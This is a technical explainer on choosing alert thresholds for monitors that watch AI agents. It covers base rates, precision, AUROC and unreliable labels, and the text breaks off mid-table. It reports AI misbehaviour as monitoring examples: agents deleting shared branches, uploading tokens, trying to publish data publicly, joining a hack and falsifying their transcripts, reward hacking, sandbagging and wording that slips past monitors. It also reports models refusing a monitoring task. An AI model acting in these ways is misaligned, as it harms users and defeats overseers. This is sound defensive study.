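# Setting alert thresholds for AI misbehaviour monitors when the labels are unreliable

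## How a monitor's score becomes an alert

A misbehaviour monitor is a system that scores an AI model's activity for signs that the model is deceiving its users, sabotaging their work or helping someone do harm. Developers run monitors on chat assistants and on agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and sending messages. The operator (whoever runs the monitor) picks a threshold, and any item that scores at or above it raises an alert. An alert may only add a line to a log, or it may stop the agent.

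Operators monitor agents because they do not fully trust training to remove bad behaviour. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) covers scheming, where an agent covertly pursues goals its developers never intended, and points out that training against it might only teach a model to hide it better. The cases in developers' own logs can be more mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor inside the company's coding agent, mentions an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness.

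A threshold that is too low sets off alerts on harmless work all day, while one that is too high misses misbehaviour. To choose a threshold, an operator has to know how often the monitor errs at each setting, which is measured using labels. Labels are recorded judgments, by people or other models, about whether an item is misbehaviour, and they can be wrong.

### Three kinds of monitor

The cheapest kind is the activation probe. As a language model processes text it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the probe multiplies each token's activations x by learned weights w, averages over the n tokens of the text, and squeezes the result into a score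 between 0 and 1:

score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·x + b )

Here b is a learned constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model over the same text. But probes are fragile. Kramár's team at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

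A trained classifier is a separate model, tuned on labelled examples, that reads the text itself. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, tuned one of the company's smaller language models on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier reads the user's prompt first and then the answer, in batches, as the main model produces it. An earlier Anthropic system judged answers on their own, and attackers got past it by having the model write in metaphors or code words that looked innocent without the question.

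The third kind is a general-purpose language model instructed to look for misbehaviour in a transcript. In the version that Storf and colleagues tested, the monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues) and their outputs. It reasons in writing and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. When the reply contains no usable score, the system records a 5, so raising the alert threshold from 5 to 6 stops all of these failed readings from triggering alerts.

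There is no agreement on how much such a monitor should read. Storf and colleagues withhold the agent's private reasoning, because it may not reflect what drives the agent's actions and may become illegible. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose and the tool outputs, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve something; putting them back made the monitor perform worse on the company's test set. By contrast, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, examines the agent's reasoning as well as its tool use. An operator can also combine different kinds of monitor. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal system with activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, further investigation and finally a human response.

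### One session, from score to response

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. An agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it planned to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

Suppose a monitor scores every action in that session from 1 to 10, with an alert threshold of 8. Writing the report scores 1, the failed upload scores 2, and the attempt to publish scores 9, so the monitor raises an alert before the command runs. The operator chooses in advance what an alert triggers. In Anthropic's system, it blocks the command and tells the agent to find a safer route. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and hands control to a human. If the same monitor had run only on finished sessions, it would have given the same score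 and raised the same alert, but the report would already have been public.

When a monitor scores each step, a session triggers an alert as soon as one step reaches the threshold, so the session's score is effectively its highest step score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, but its signal measures safety, so a low value raises the alarm. In this report, a higher score always means more suspicion. Under this rule, longer sessions are more likely to produce a false alert. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless session of 100 actions has a 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one false alert, or about 33%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per action, per session or per some other unit.

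### Counting the errors

Every monitored item falls into one of four cells.

| | Real misbehaviour | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **No alert** | false negative, or miss (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- **Recall** is the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor flags: TP / (TP + FN). Some papers call it power or the true positive rate. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is one minus recall.
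- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real misbehaviour: TP / (TP + FP).
- The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the share of all items that really are misbehaviour: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

The false positive rate uses only the harmless actions in the right-hand column, and recall uses only the dangerous ones in the left, so developers can measure them on two unrelated collections of examples, and most do. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, or about 40 wrongly blocked actions. It measured a miss rate of 17%, or about nine misses, on 52 dangerous actions gathered separately. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they include only actions that somebody noticed. The two rates aren't enough to calculate precision, which uses both columns and so also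 depends on how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use.

These rates all vary with the traffic being monitored. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 Anthropic paper that preceded the work of Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test set and 26% in another with more complex technical content. An operator whose users are mostly research chemists should expect rates quite different from the average over all traffic.

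Recall varies in the same way and is harder to measure. When Anthropic made automatic blocking the default for many users of its coding agent in August 2026, it reported a miss rate of 7% on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, had designed to find the monitor's weak points. Anthropic rightly warned readers not to take this as the miss rate on real traffic. The closest figure to a real-world miss rate in either of its two articles is the 17% from those 52 noticed cases, which was measured on an earlier version.

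### The ROC curve, and what a single number hides

Lowering a threshold can only add alerts, so recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

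Researchers like AUROC because they can compute it without choosing a threshold, but this makes it a poor guide for an operator, who has to choose one. AUROC averages the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and almost none of that range is usable. False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the total, so a monitor that caught no misbehaviour below that rate and all of it above would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

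Real monitors come close to this. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, tested a probe for falsification that reached an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsification at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the false positive rate is per turn while recall is per session, and a long harmless session has many turns that could each trigger a false positive.

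AUROC can also hide differences between monitors. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes and language-model monitors had fairly similar AUROCs on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which agents pursue a hidden harmful goal alongside the assigned one. In two other comparisons, at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour had begun than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. Storf and colleagues address this problem by scoring their monitors only on the part of the curve below a 20% false positive rate. That is an improvement, but 20% is still 200 times the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set some of their classifiers to flag ordinary chats (0.1%).

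Some monitors answer only yes or no, so they have no visible threshold. The operator instead trades false positives against misses by rewording the instructions. Anthropic's monitor makes a quick first pass with instructions to err on the side of blocking. This pass wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones in the set of 52. A second pass, with instructions to reason carefully, re-examines only the flagged actions. With both passes, the false positive rate falls to 0.4% and the miss rate rises to 17%.

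### Different responses, different thresholds

The right threshold depends on what happens when a score crosses it. Storf and colleagues distinguish monitors that block actions in real time, monitors that flag finished tasks for human review, and analysis of old logs. A false alarm uses a little storage in a log, takes a trained person's time in a review queue, and interrupts somebody's legitimate work if it triggers an automatic block. One monitor can be used for all three, with a separate threshold for each.

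A system can use very different thresholds for escalating a request and for refusing it. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Refusing that much traffic would be intolerable, but the system refuses only 0.05%, based on a weighted combination of the two scores. Kramár and colleagues instead put two thresholds on a single probe score. Their system allows requests that score at or below the lower threshold, treats those at or above the upper one as attacks, and has a language model decide the rest.

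Blocking does not necessarily need the strictest threshold. In Anthropic's coding agent, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. Anthropic says this makes its false positives tolerable, and that a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem if each one ended the session. A block that an agent can recover from in seconds may well be less of a burden than a page of transcript that a reviewer has to read.

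### An example deployment

A hypothetical operator runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a week, and 100 of them are misbehaviour, a base rate of 0.01%. That volume is plausible, since Tarre reports that OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. The operator's monitor scores whole sessions, and the operator is considering three thresholds.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Misbehaving sessions caught | Missed |
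|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (loose) | 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| B (middle) | 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| C (strict) | 0.01% | 40% | 40 | 60 |

All three are points on one ROC curve. Moving from C to A catches 50 more of the 100 misbehaving sessions and increases the operator's alerts from about 140 a week to about 10,000.

These figures are made up, and a real operator would not have them. The false positive rate is easier to approximate than recall or the base rate. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so at A and B the share of all sessions that the monitor flags is close to the false positive rate, and anyone can count flags. The approximation is worse at C, where the monitor flags 0.014% of sessions, 40% more than the true false positive rate of 0.01%. Counting flags does not help with recall or the base rate. At B, the operator would have to find 30 misbehaving sessions among about 999,000 that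 raised no alert, and recognise the misbehaviour when reading them.

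## Why most alerts are false when misbehaviour is rare

At threshold A, the loosest of the three in the example deployment, the monitor catches 90 of the week's 100 misbehaving sessions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, a precision of about 0.9%. Threshold B gives 70 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 6.5%. Even at C, where the monitor flags only one harmless session in 10,000, 40 of about 140 alerts are real (29%).

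A good monitor can still produce mostly false alerts. Harmless sessions outnumber misbehaving ones by 9,999 to 1, so flagging even a tiny share of them creates a long queue.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A session picked at random has a probability πr of being misbehaviour that raises an alert, and a probability (1 − π)f of being harmless and raising one anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

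precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For threshold B, that is 0.00007 / (0.00007 + 0.0009999), or 6.5%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds that an alert is real = π/(1 − π) × r/f

The likelihood ratio, r/f, is 90 at A, 700 at B and 4,000 at C. The odds of misbehaviour before any alert are 1 to 9,999, so an alert raises them to about 1 to 111 at A, 1 to 14 at B and 1 to 2.5 at C. A monitor would need a likelihood ratio of 9,999 for half of its alerts to be real. With 70% recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 14,000.

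All of these figures assume 100 misbehaving sessions a week, and nobody has measured that number. If the true figure is 10 or 1,000, the same monitor with the same thresholds has a very different precision:

| Misbehaving sessions per week | Precision at A | Precision at B | Precision at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 6.5% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 41% | 80% |

At the looser thresholds, the operator can't easily tell these cases apart by the number of alerts. At threshold A, a hundredfold increase in misbehaviour, from 10 sessions to 1,000, raises the weekly total from 10,009 alerts to 10,890, a change that ordinary variation in traffic could hide. Reviewing the alerts would show the precision of a threshold already in use, if the reviewers can recognise misbehaviour. To predict the precision of a new threshold, the operator needs to estimate the base rate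 through an audit that includes sessions without alerts.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. B's 1,070 alerts contain 70 misbehaving sessions, while 1,070 sessions picked at random would contain about 0.1 on average. Whether 14 false alerts for each real one is acceptable depends on how much effort reviews take and how much harm missed cases do.

### The argument's origin in computer security

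*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

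Axelsson then imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision falls to about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. Several of the published detectors in Axelsson's comparison had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this network, although a few had rates that were nearly low enough.

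The example deployment has the same asymmetry. At B, raising recall from 70% to 100% would increase precision only from 6.5% to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 12.3%. The false positive rate can also, in principle, keep falling by factors of ten after recall has reached its limit of 100%.

Axelsson also pointed out the reverse effect, which can mislead an operator into thinking that a monitor works well. At B, 99.997% of the sessions that raise no alert are harmless. But 99.99% of all sessions are harmless, so the first figure is high mainly because misbehaviour is rare.

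Axelsson's network was hypothetical, but *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports alert counts from a real company, MagicSchool AI, whose AI products serve teachers and pupils. Its monitors are language models that look for failures such as mishandled student safety, false claims and broken output. Only 24 of 4,002 flags were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. The company also had a second language model re-examine 140,000 failures recorded over six months, and the second model did not corroborate 94% of them. Some of those flags may still have been correct, because the second model can be wrong too.

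The team then rewrote the monitors' instructions so that they would give a fail only for clear, material failures. It also chose a suitable model for each monitor and, for most of them, required several repeated runs to agree before raising a flag. The total fell to 88 flags, of which 43 were real (49%). The number of real alerts rose from 24 to 43, which stricter thresholds alone could not have achieved, because raising a threshold never adds real alerts. The changes improved the monitors' ROC curves. The new monitors also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check, but these were deliberately unambiguous, so the result is little guide to how well the monitors catch subtle failures.

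### Per action or per session

Axelsson treated ten log records as one event. Magonia's *Determining an Acceptable False Positive Rate for Your SOC*, a guide for security operations centres, analyses the same network but counts each record separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Axelsson's version produces 100 false alarms a day and Magonia's produces 1,000. Precision is about 2% in both because the number of real alerts also rises tenfold, but Magonia's version leaves ten times as many alerts to review.

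The choice of unit matters even more for AI agents, because false alerts accumulate over the hundreds of actions that one session may contain. For a session of n harmless actions, each with an independent probability p of a false alert,

chance of at least one false alert = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the 0.1% false positive rate at threshold B were per action, every session had 200 actions, and false positives were independent, about 18% of harmless sessions would raise an alert. That is about 181,000 sessions a week instead of 1,000. Even if the monitor caught all 100 misbehaving sessions, only about one flagged session in 1,800 would be a real case. To bring the rate per session back down to 0.1%, the operator would need a false positive rate per action of about one in 200,000.

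Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a harmless but odd-looking command may appear many times in one session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold whatever the dependence: the share of sessions with at least one false alert lies between p and np, here 0.1% and 20%. The share is lowest when the same few sessions trigger a false alert on every action, and highest when no session triggers more than one. Both cases produce about 200,000 false alerts a week, so clustering helps only if the operator reviews each session's alerts together.

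Recall and the base rate also depend on the unit. A session with several bad actions gives the monitor several chances to catch it, which raises recall per session. The base rate is lower when the operator counts actions. If each misbehaving session contains three bad actions out of 200, a base rate of 0.01% per session is only 0.00015% per action. Combining a false positive rate per action with a base rate per session therefore makes the estimated precision far too high. This mistake is easy to make when the two figures come from different documents.

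### Why a high AUROC does not help

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. It compares one misbehaving session with one harmless session, but the example deployment has 9,999 harmless sessions for each misbehaving one. An AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of harmless sessions score above a randomly chosen misbehaving one. In this deployment, that is about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions.

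Because this is an average, very different monitors can have the same AUROC. A monitor that scores 99 of the 100 misbehaving sessions above every harmless session, and the remaining one below all of them, has an AUROC of 0.99 and can catch 99 cases without a false alert. The monitor in the previous section that caught nothing below a 1% false positive rate also had an AUROC of 0.99. Here it would raise 9,999 false alerts before catching anything, so its precision could never exceed 1%.

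*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured how the rarity of attacks affects the precision of detectors of hijacked agents, which follow an attacker's instructions planted in something they read, such as an email. One simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. On a test set where half the sessions are attacks, those rates would give a precision of 80%. When attacks make up 2% of sessions, precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. When they make up 0.1%, precision is 0.4%.

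Test sets rarely resemble the second or third of those conditions. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. The same problem affects tools that predict violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that such a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% when half of the people assessed become violent, and about 10% when 3% do.

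Precision depends on the kind of harmless traffic as well as the amount. The classifier that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it were hard negatives, so an operator who knew the base rate exactly could still misjudge precision by a factor of three.

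Two versions of a monitor can have nearly the same AUROC but very different precision. Meta's AlignmentCheck is a set of instructions for a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. Abbasi and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. The AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934, respectively. Under the released alert rule, recall was also similar, at 90% and 88%, but the Llama version wrongly flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be about 10% for the Llama version and 32% for the Claude version.

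Gao found that a probe on an agent's activations reached an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo. But with its threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once in ten attempts. The AUROC is based on single attempts and the 38 cases are groups of attempts, so the two figures do not describe quite the same task, and 38 is a small sample. Still, the result counts against approving a monitor on its AUROC alone.

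### METR's transcripts and a rerun with newer models

The best-known public test of monitors on agent transcripts comes from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Its dataset, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and confirmed 1,014 as harmless. MALT mainly covers reward hacking, where an agent exploits a task or its scoring in a way the designers didn't intend, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms.

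METR had language models read each transcript in chunks and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its researchers estimated they could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

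The choice is reasonable for that purpose. MALT has 103 examples of reward hacking that arose without prompting. For these and the 1,014 confirmed harmless runs, METR's rates imply about 90 real alerts and 51 false ones, a precision of 64%. But METR warns that the frequency of misbehaviour in MALT doesn't indicate its real base rate, because the team searched for misbehaviour using odd scores and suspicious keywords. In the example deployment, the same monitor would raise 87 real alerts a week and about 50,000 false ones, a precision of 0.17%.

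A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests. METR had just relied on AI models to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, from agents involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had warned that those models were often unreliable. Hall and Thompson tested two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, alongside the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's instructions almost unchanged so the results would be comparable. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task.

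At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The improvement on reward hacking may be smaller than it looks. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98%, and GPT-5 was already METR's best monitor in 2025. With about a hundred examples, the gap between 87% and 98% is about eleven transcripts.

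Detection of sandbagging hardly improved in a year of rapid progress. This may be because, as METR had suggested, some sandbagging leaves no trace in an agent's actions, so a deliberate failure looks like a genuine one. If so, stronger monitors reading the same transcripts will still miss those cases. Most of the sandbagging examples are also artificial. METR instructed a model to underperform, then had another model edit mentions of the instruction out of the first model's reasoning. METR says these cases are often obvious, so recall on subtler, unprompted sandbagging could well be lower.

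Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. OpenTools gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would produce that ratio only if misbehaviour occurred in about one session in 30. If misbehaviour occurred in one session in 10,000, the same monitor would raise about 510 false alarms for each real catch.

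Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance. False alarms are less of a problem for estimation, because an analyst who knows their rate can subtract them from the total. This works well when misbehaviour is common. If one session in 30 is bad, a monitor with those same error rates flags about 8.1% of sessions, clearly more than the 5% it would flag if every session were harmless. If one session in 10,000 is bad, it flags 5.009%, and the analyst would have to know the false positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point to notice any misbehaviour.

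## Where labels come from and how they go wrong

An operator who wants to measure a false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points needs labels with an error rate below 0.01%. Labels for AI misbehaviour are far less accurate than that. Operators get them from past incidents, staff reports, misbehaviour staged by researchers, simple text-matching rules, other language models and people who review alerts. All of these sources produce errors, and some kinds of error do far more damage than others.

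### Four faults

Some label errors are random, as when a reviewer clicks the wrong button, which is equally likely on any session. Other errors depend on what happened in the session. A reviewer who skims is more likely to miss one altered line in a 300-step session than a deleted database. The label and the monitor can also be wrong on the same sessions if both rely on the same cue. Sessions that nobody examined have no label.

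Errors that the labellers and the monitor share are the hardest to notice. Suppose the labellers miss 40 of the 100 misbehaving sessions in the example deployment, and the monitor flags 54 of the 100. If the labellers' misses are random, the monitor will flag about 54% of the 60 sessions they labelled as misbehaviour, so the measured recall will be close to the true recall. But suppose the agents write about their plans in only 60 of the sessions, and the labellers and the monitor both look for such remarks. The labellers then find exactly those 60, and all 54 sessions the monitor flags are among them, so the measured recall is 90%. The labels contain 40 errors in both cases, and the operator could not tell from the labelled data which case applies.

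Missing labels also make a monitor look better than it is. At threshold B, reviewers who check every alert find 70 misbehaving sessions, but another 30 raise no alert. An operator who treats every unflagged session as harmless would calculate a recall of 70 out of 70, when the true recall is 70 out of 100. To correct this, somebody has to review sessions that raised no alert.

### Labels from real use

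Human review of the 1,070 weekly alerts at threshold B would take about 270 hours at 15 minutes per alert, which is full-time work for seven people. Labels from this review cover only what the monitor already flags, so they over-represent the misbehaviour it is good at catching.

Reviewers also need to see more than an agent's finished work. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that had to group a telecom company's billing records by customer. One worked out the groups from the records, while the other found the hidden answers in a public code repository and copied them into the required format. Both got full marks, and because the finished files don't show how the agents made them, a reviewer who read only the files would label both runs harmless.

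Zheng and colleagues had three annotators independently examine each of 456 agent runs, then settled the disagreements. In the final labels, 314 runs (69%) contained reward hacking. That share is not a base rate, because the researchers selected the runs from more than 31,000 and the collection includes deliberately elicited exploits.

Past incidents provide examples of unstaged misbehaviour, but they are few and expensive to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 in credits for running AI models. That is about $300 for each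 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the money also paid for analysing more than 70,000 messages and files. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which would add to the cost.

Transcripts from the same incident can be very similar, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent examples. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to a single internal research model. All or nearly all of the agents had tasks from the same cybersecurity benchmark, and they copied methods from each other. A threshold that works on these transcripts may not work on transcripts from other models or tasks.

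The records can also be false. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts show some commands that differ from those the agent ran. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but successful tampering might be undetectable.

Staff reports take almost no effort to collect, and they helped identify the 52 dangerous actions on which Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate. Staff are more likely to report sudden, visible damage, such as a deleted code branch. Their reports are especially likely to leave out deception, because an employee whom an agent has deceived doesn't know there is anything to report. Staff can also report misbehaviour that didn't happen, such as when an annoyed user describes a clumsy mistake as sabotage.

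### Staged misbehaviour

Researchers can stage misbehaviour in large quantities, and they know what they told the model to do. Some designs also provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the agent exploited the shortcut. The agents could have ignored it, so exploiting it is less artificial than misbehaving on instruction.

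However, small gaps are normal. On the one task scored by accuracy, 69% of the runs that the study's judges labelled honest also did worse on the hidden data, usually by very little, so someone still has to decide how large a gap counts as misbehaviour.

Staged collections over-represent the kinds of misbehaviour that their design makes easy. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave agents permission to game the scoring of research tasks and had them write summaries of their methods. In three quarters of the 923 summaries, the agent had used test answers that the tasks left accessible. A panel of language models caught 97% of these cases but missed between 11% and 54% of cases of the rarer kinds, depending on the kind. A monitor's overall recall on this collection therefore mainly measures how well it catches agents using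 leaked answers.

Staging can also change what a label means. A model that says something false because a researcher told it to play a liar may not be trying to deceive anyone.

### Why deception is especially hard to label

Deception is harder to label than an action such as deleting a file, which a reviewer can check in the logs, because it depends on what the agent believed and intended. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. It argues that researchers cannot test whether a detector works because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest in this sense.

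One difficulty is telling deliberate deception from learned habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or only picked up a habit of wording. Researchers cannot tell which from one summary; they would have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too.

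Labels can also go wrong when a model is role-playing. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that all was well, and described its own rigid posture and racing pulse. MASK's rules would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably treating the prompt as a fiction exercise. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. They accept that the question may have drawn the model's attention to how artificial the prompts were.

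A prompt may also change what a model believes. Labellers often establish a model's belief in one conversation, then label a statement in another conversation a lie if it contradicts that belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify as Gemini again. If Gemini believed the instruction that it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying when it repeated the claim.

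Observers can often infer an animal's belief from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A chat model also only produces text, so there may be no action to compare with its words. Agents are somewhat easier to judge because their actions may contradict what they say.

Deception can be labelled from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without reasoning in writing. But this method labels a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. It also produces the shared error described above. A monitor that merely looks for talk of deceiving people will match the labels very well, and the test can't show whether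 it would catch an agent that doesn't write down its plans.

Labelling statements as known falsehoods rather than as deception still requires someone to establish what the model believed. Training a model to lie has a similar weakness, because the model may learn a reflex rather than deliberate deception. A detector trained on simple cases may well work on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but researchers have no trustworthy examples to confirm it.

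Specific behaviours in current models may be easier to label than an intention to deceive, and for most operators they are the better target. For example, a reviewer can check the log to see whether an agent reported a failed test as passed. Good results on such labels are evidence that the monitor catches false reports, but not that it detects an intention to deceive.

### Labels from matching text

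A script that searches for fixed phrases can label a million replies for very little money. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used a list of refusal phrases to decide whether 15 language models had refused or answered each request. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the script had labelled as answered found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. An operator who took "answered" to mean "gave harmful help" would have been wrong on about 90% of these 135 replies.

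The errors depend on how each model typically responds. OLMoE-1B-7B began answers with "As an AI" even when it complied, so the script counted them as refusals. Qwen2.5-3B refused by redirecting the conversation, which the script counted as answering. Where some models refused and others did not, the labels for these two were mostly wrong, so Mishra and colleagues left both out of the averages for that comparison. A larger sample would not have corrected these errors, because averaging removes only random error.

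Wrong labels also made an activation-based monitor look better than it was. At the same false positive rate, the monitor flagged 44% of harmful requests, while the models appeared to refuse only 32%. However, the script had mislabelled some refusals as answers. The monitor could detect these refusals because it read each model's activations just before the reply, where the decision to refuse is already detectable. Mishra and colleagues conclude that much of the monitor's apparent advantage over the models came from the script's errors. They cannot say exactly how much, because the audit did not specifically sample the replies that the monitor had flagged.

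### Language-model judges

A judge model can apply a written rubric to far more transcripts than people could read. Prasad and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each label the same 1,258 runs. Huang and colleagues used a panel of three models, and Zheng and colleagues compared a single judge with their human labels.

| Test | What the judges saw | Result |
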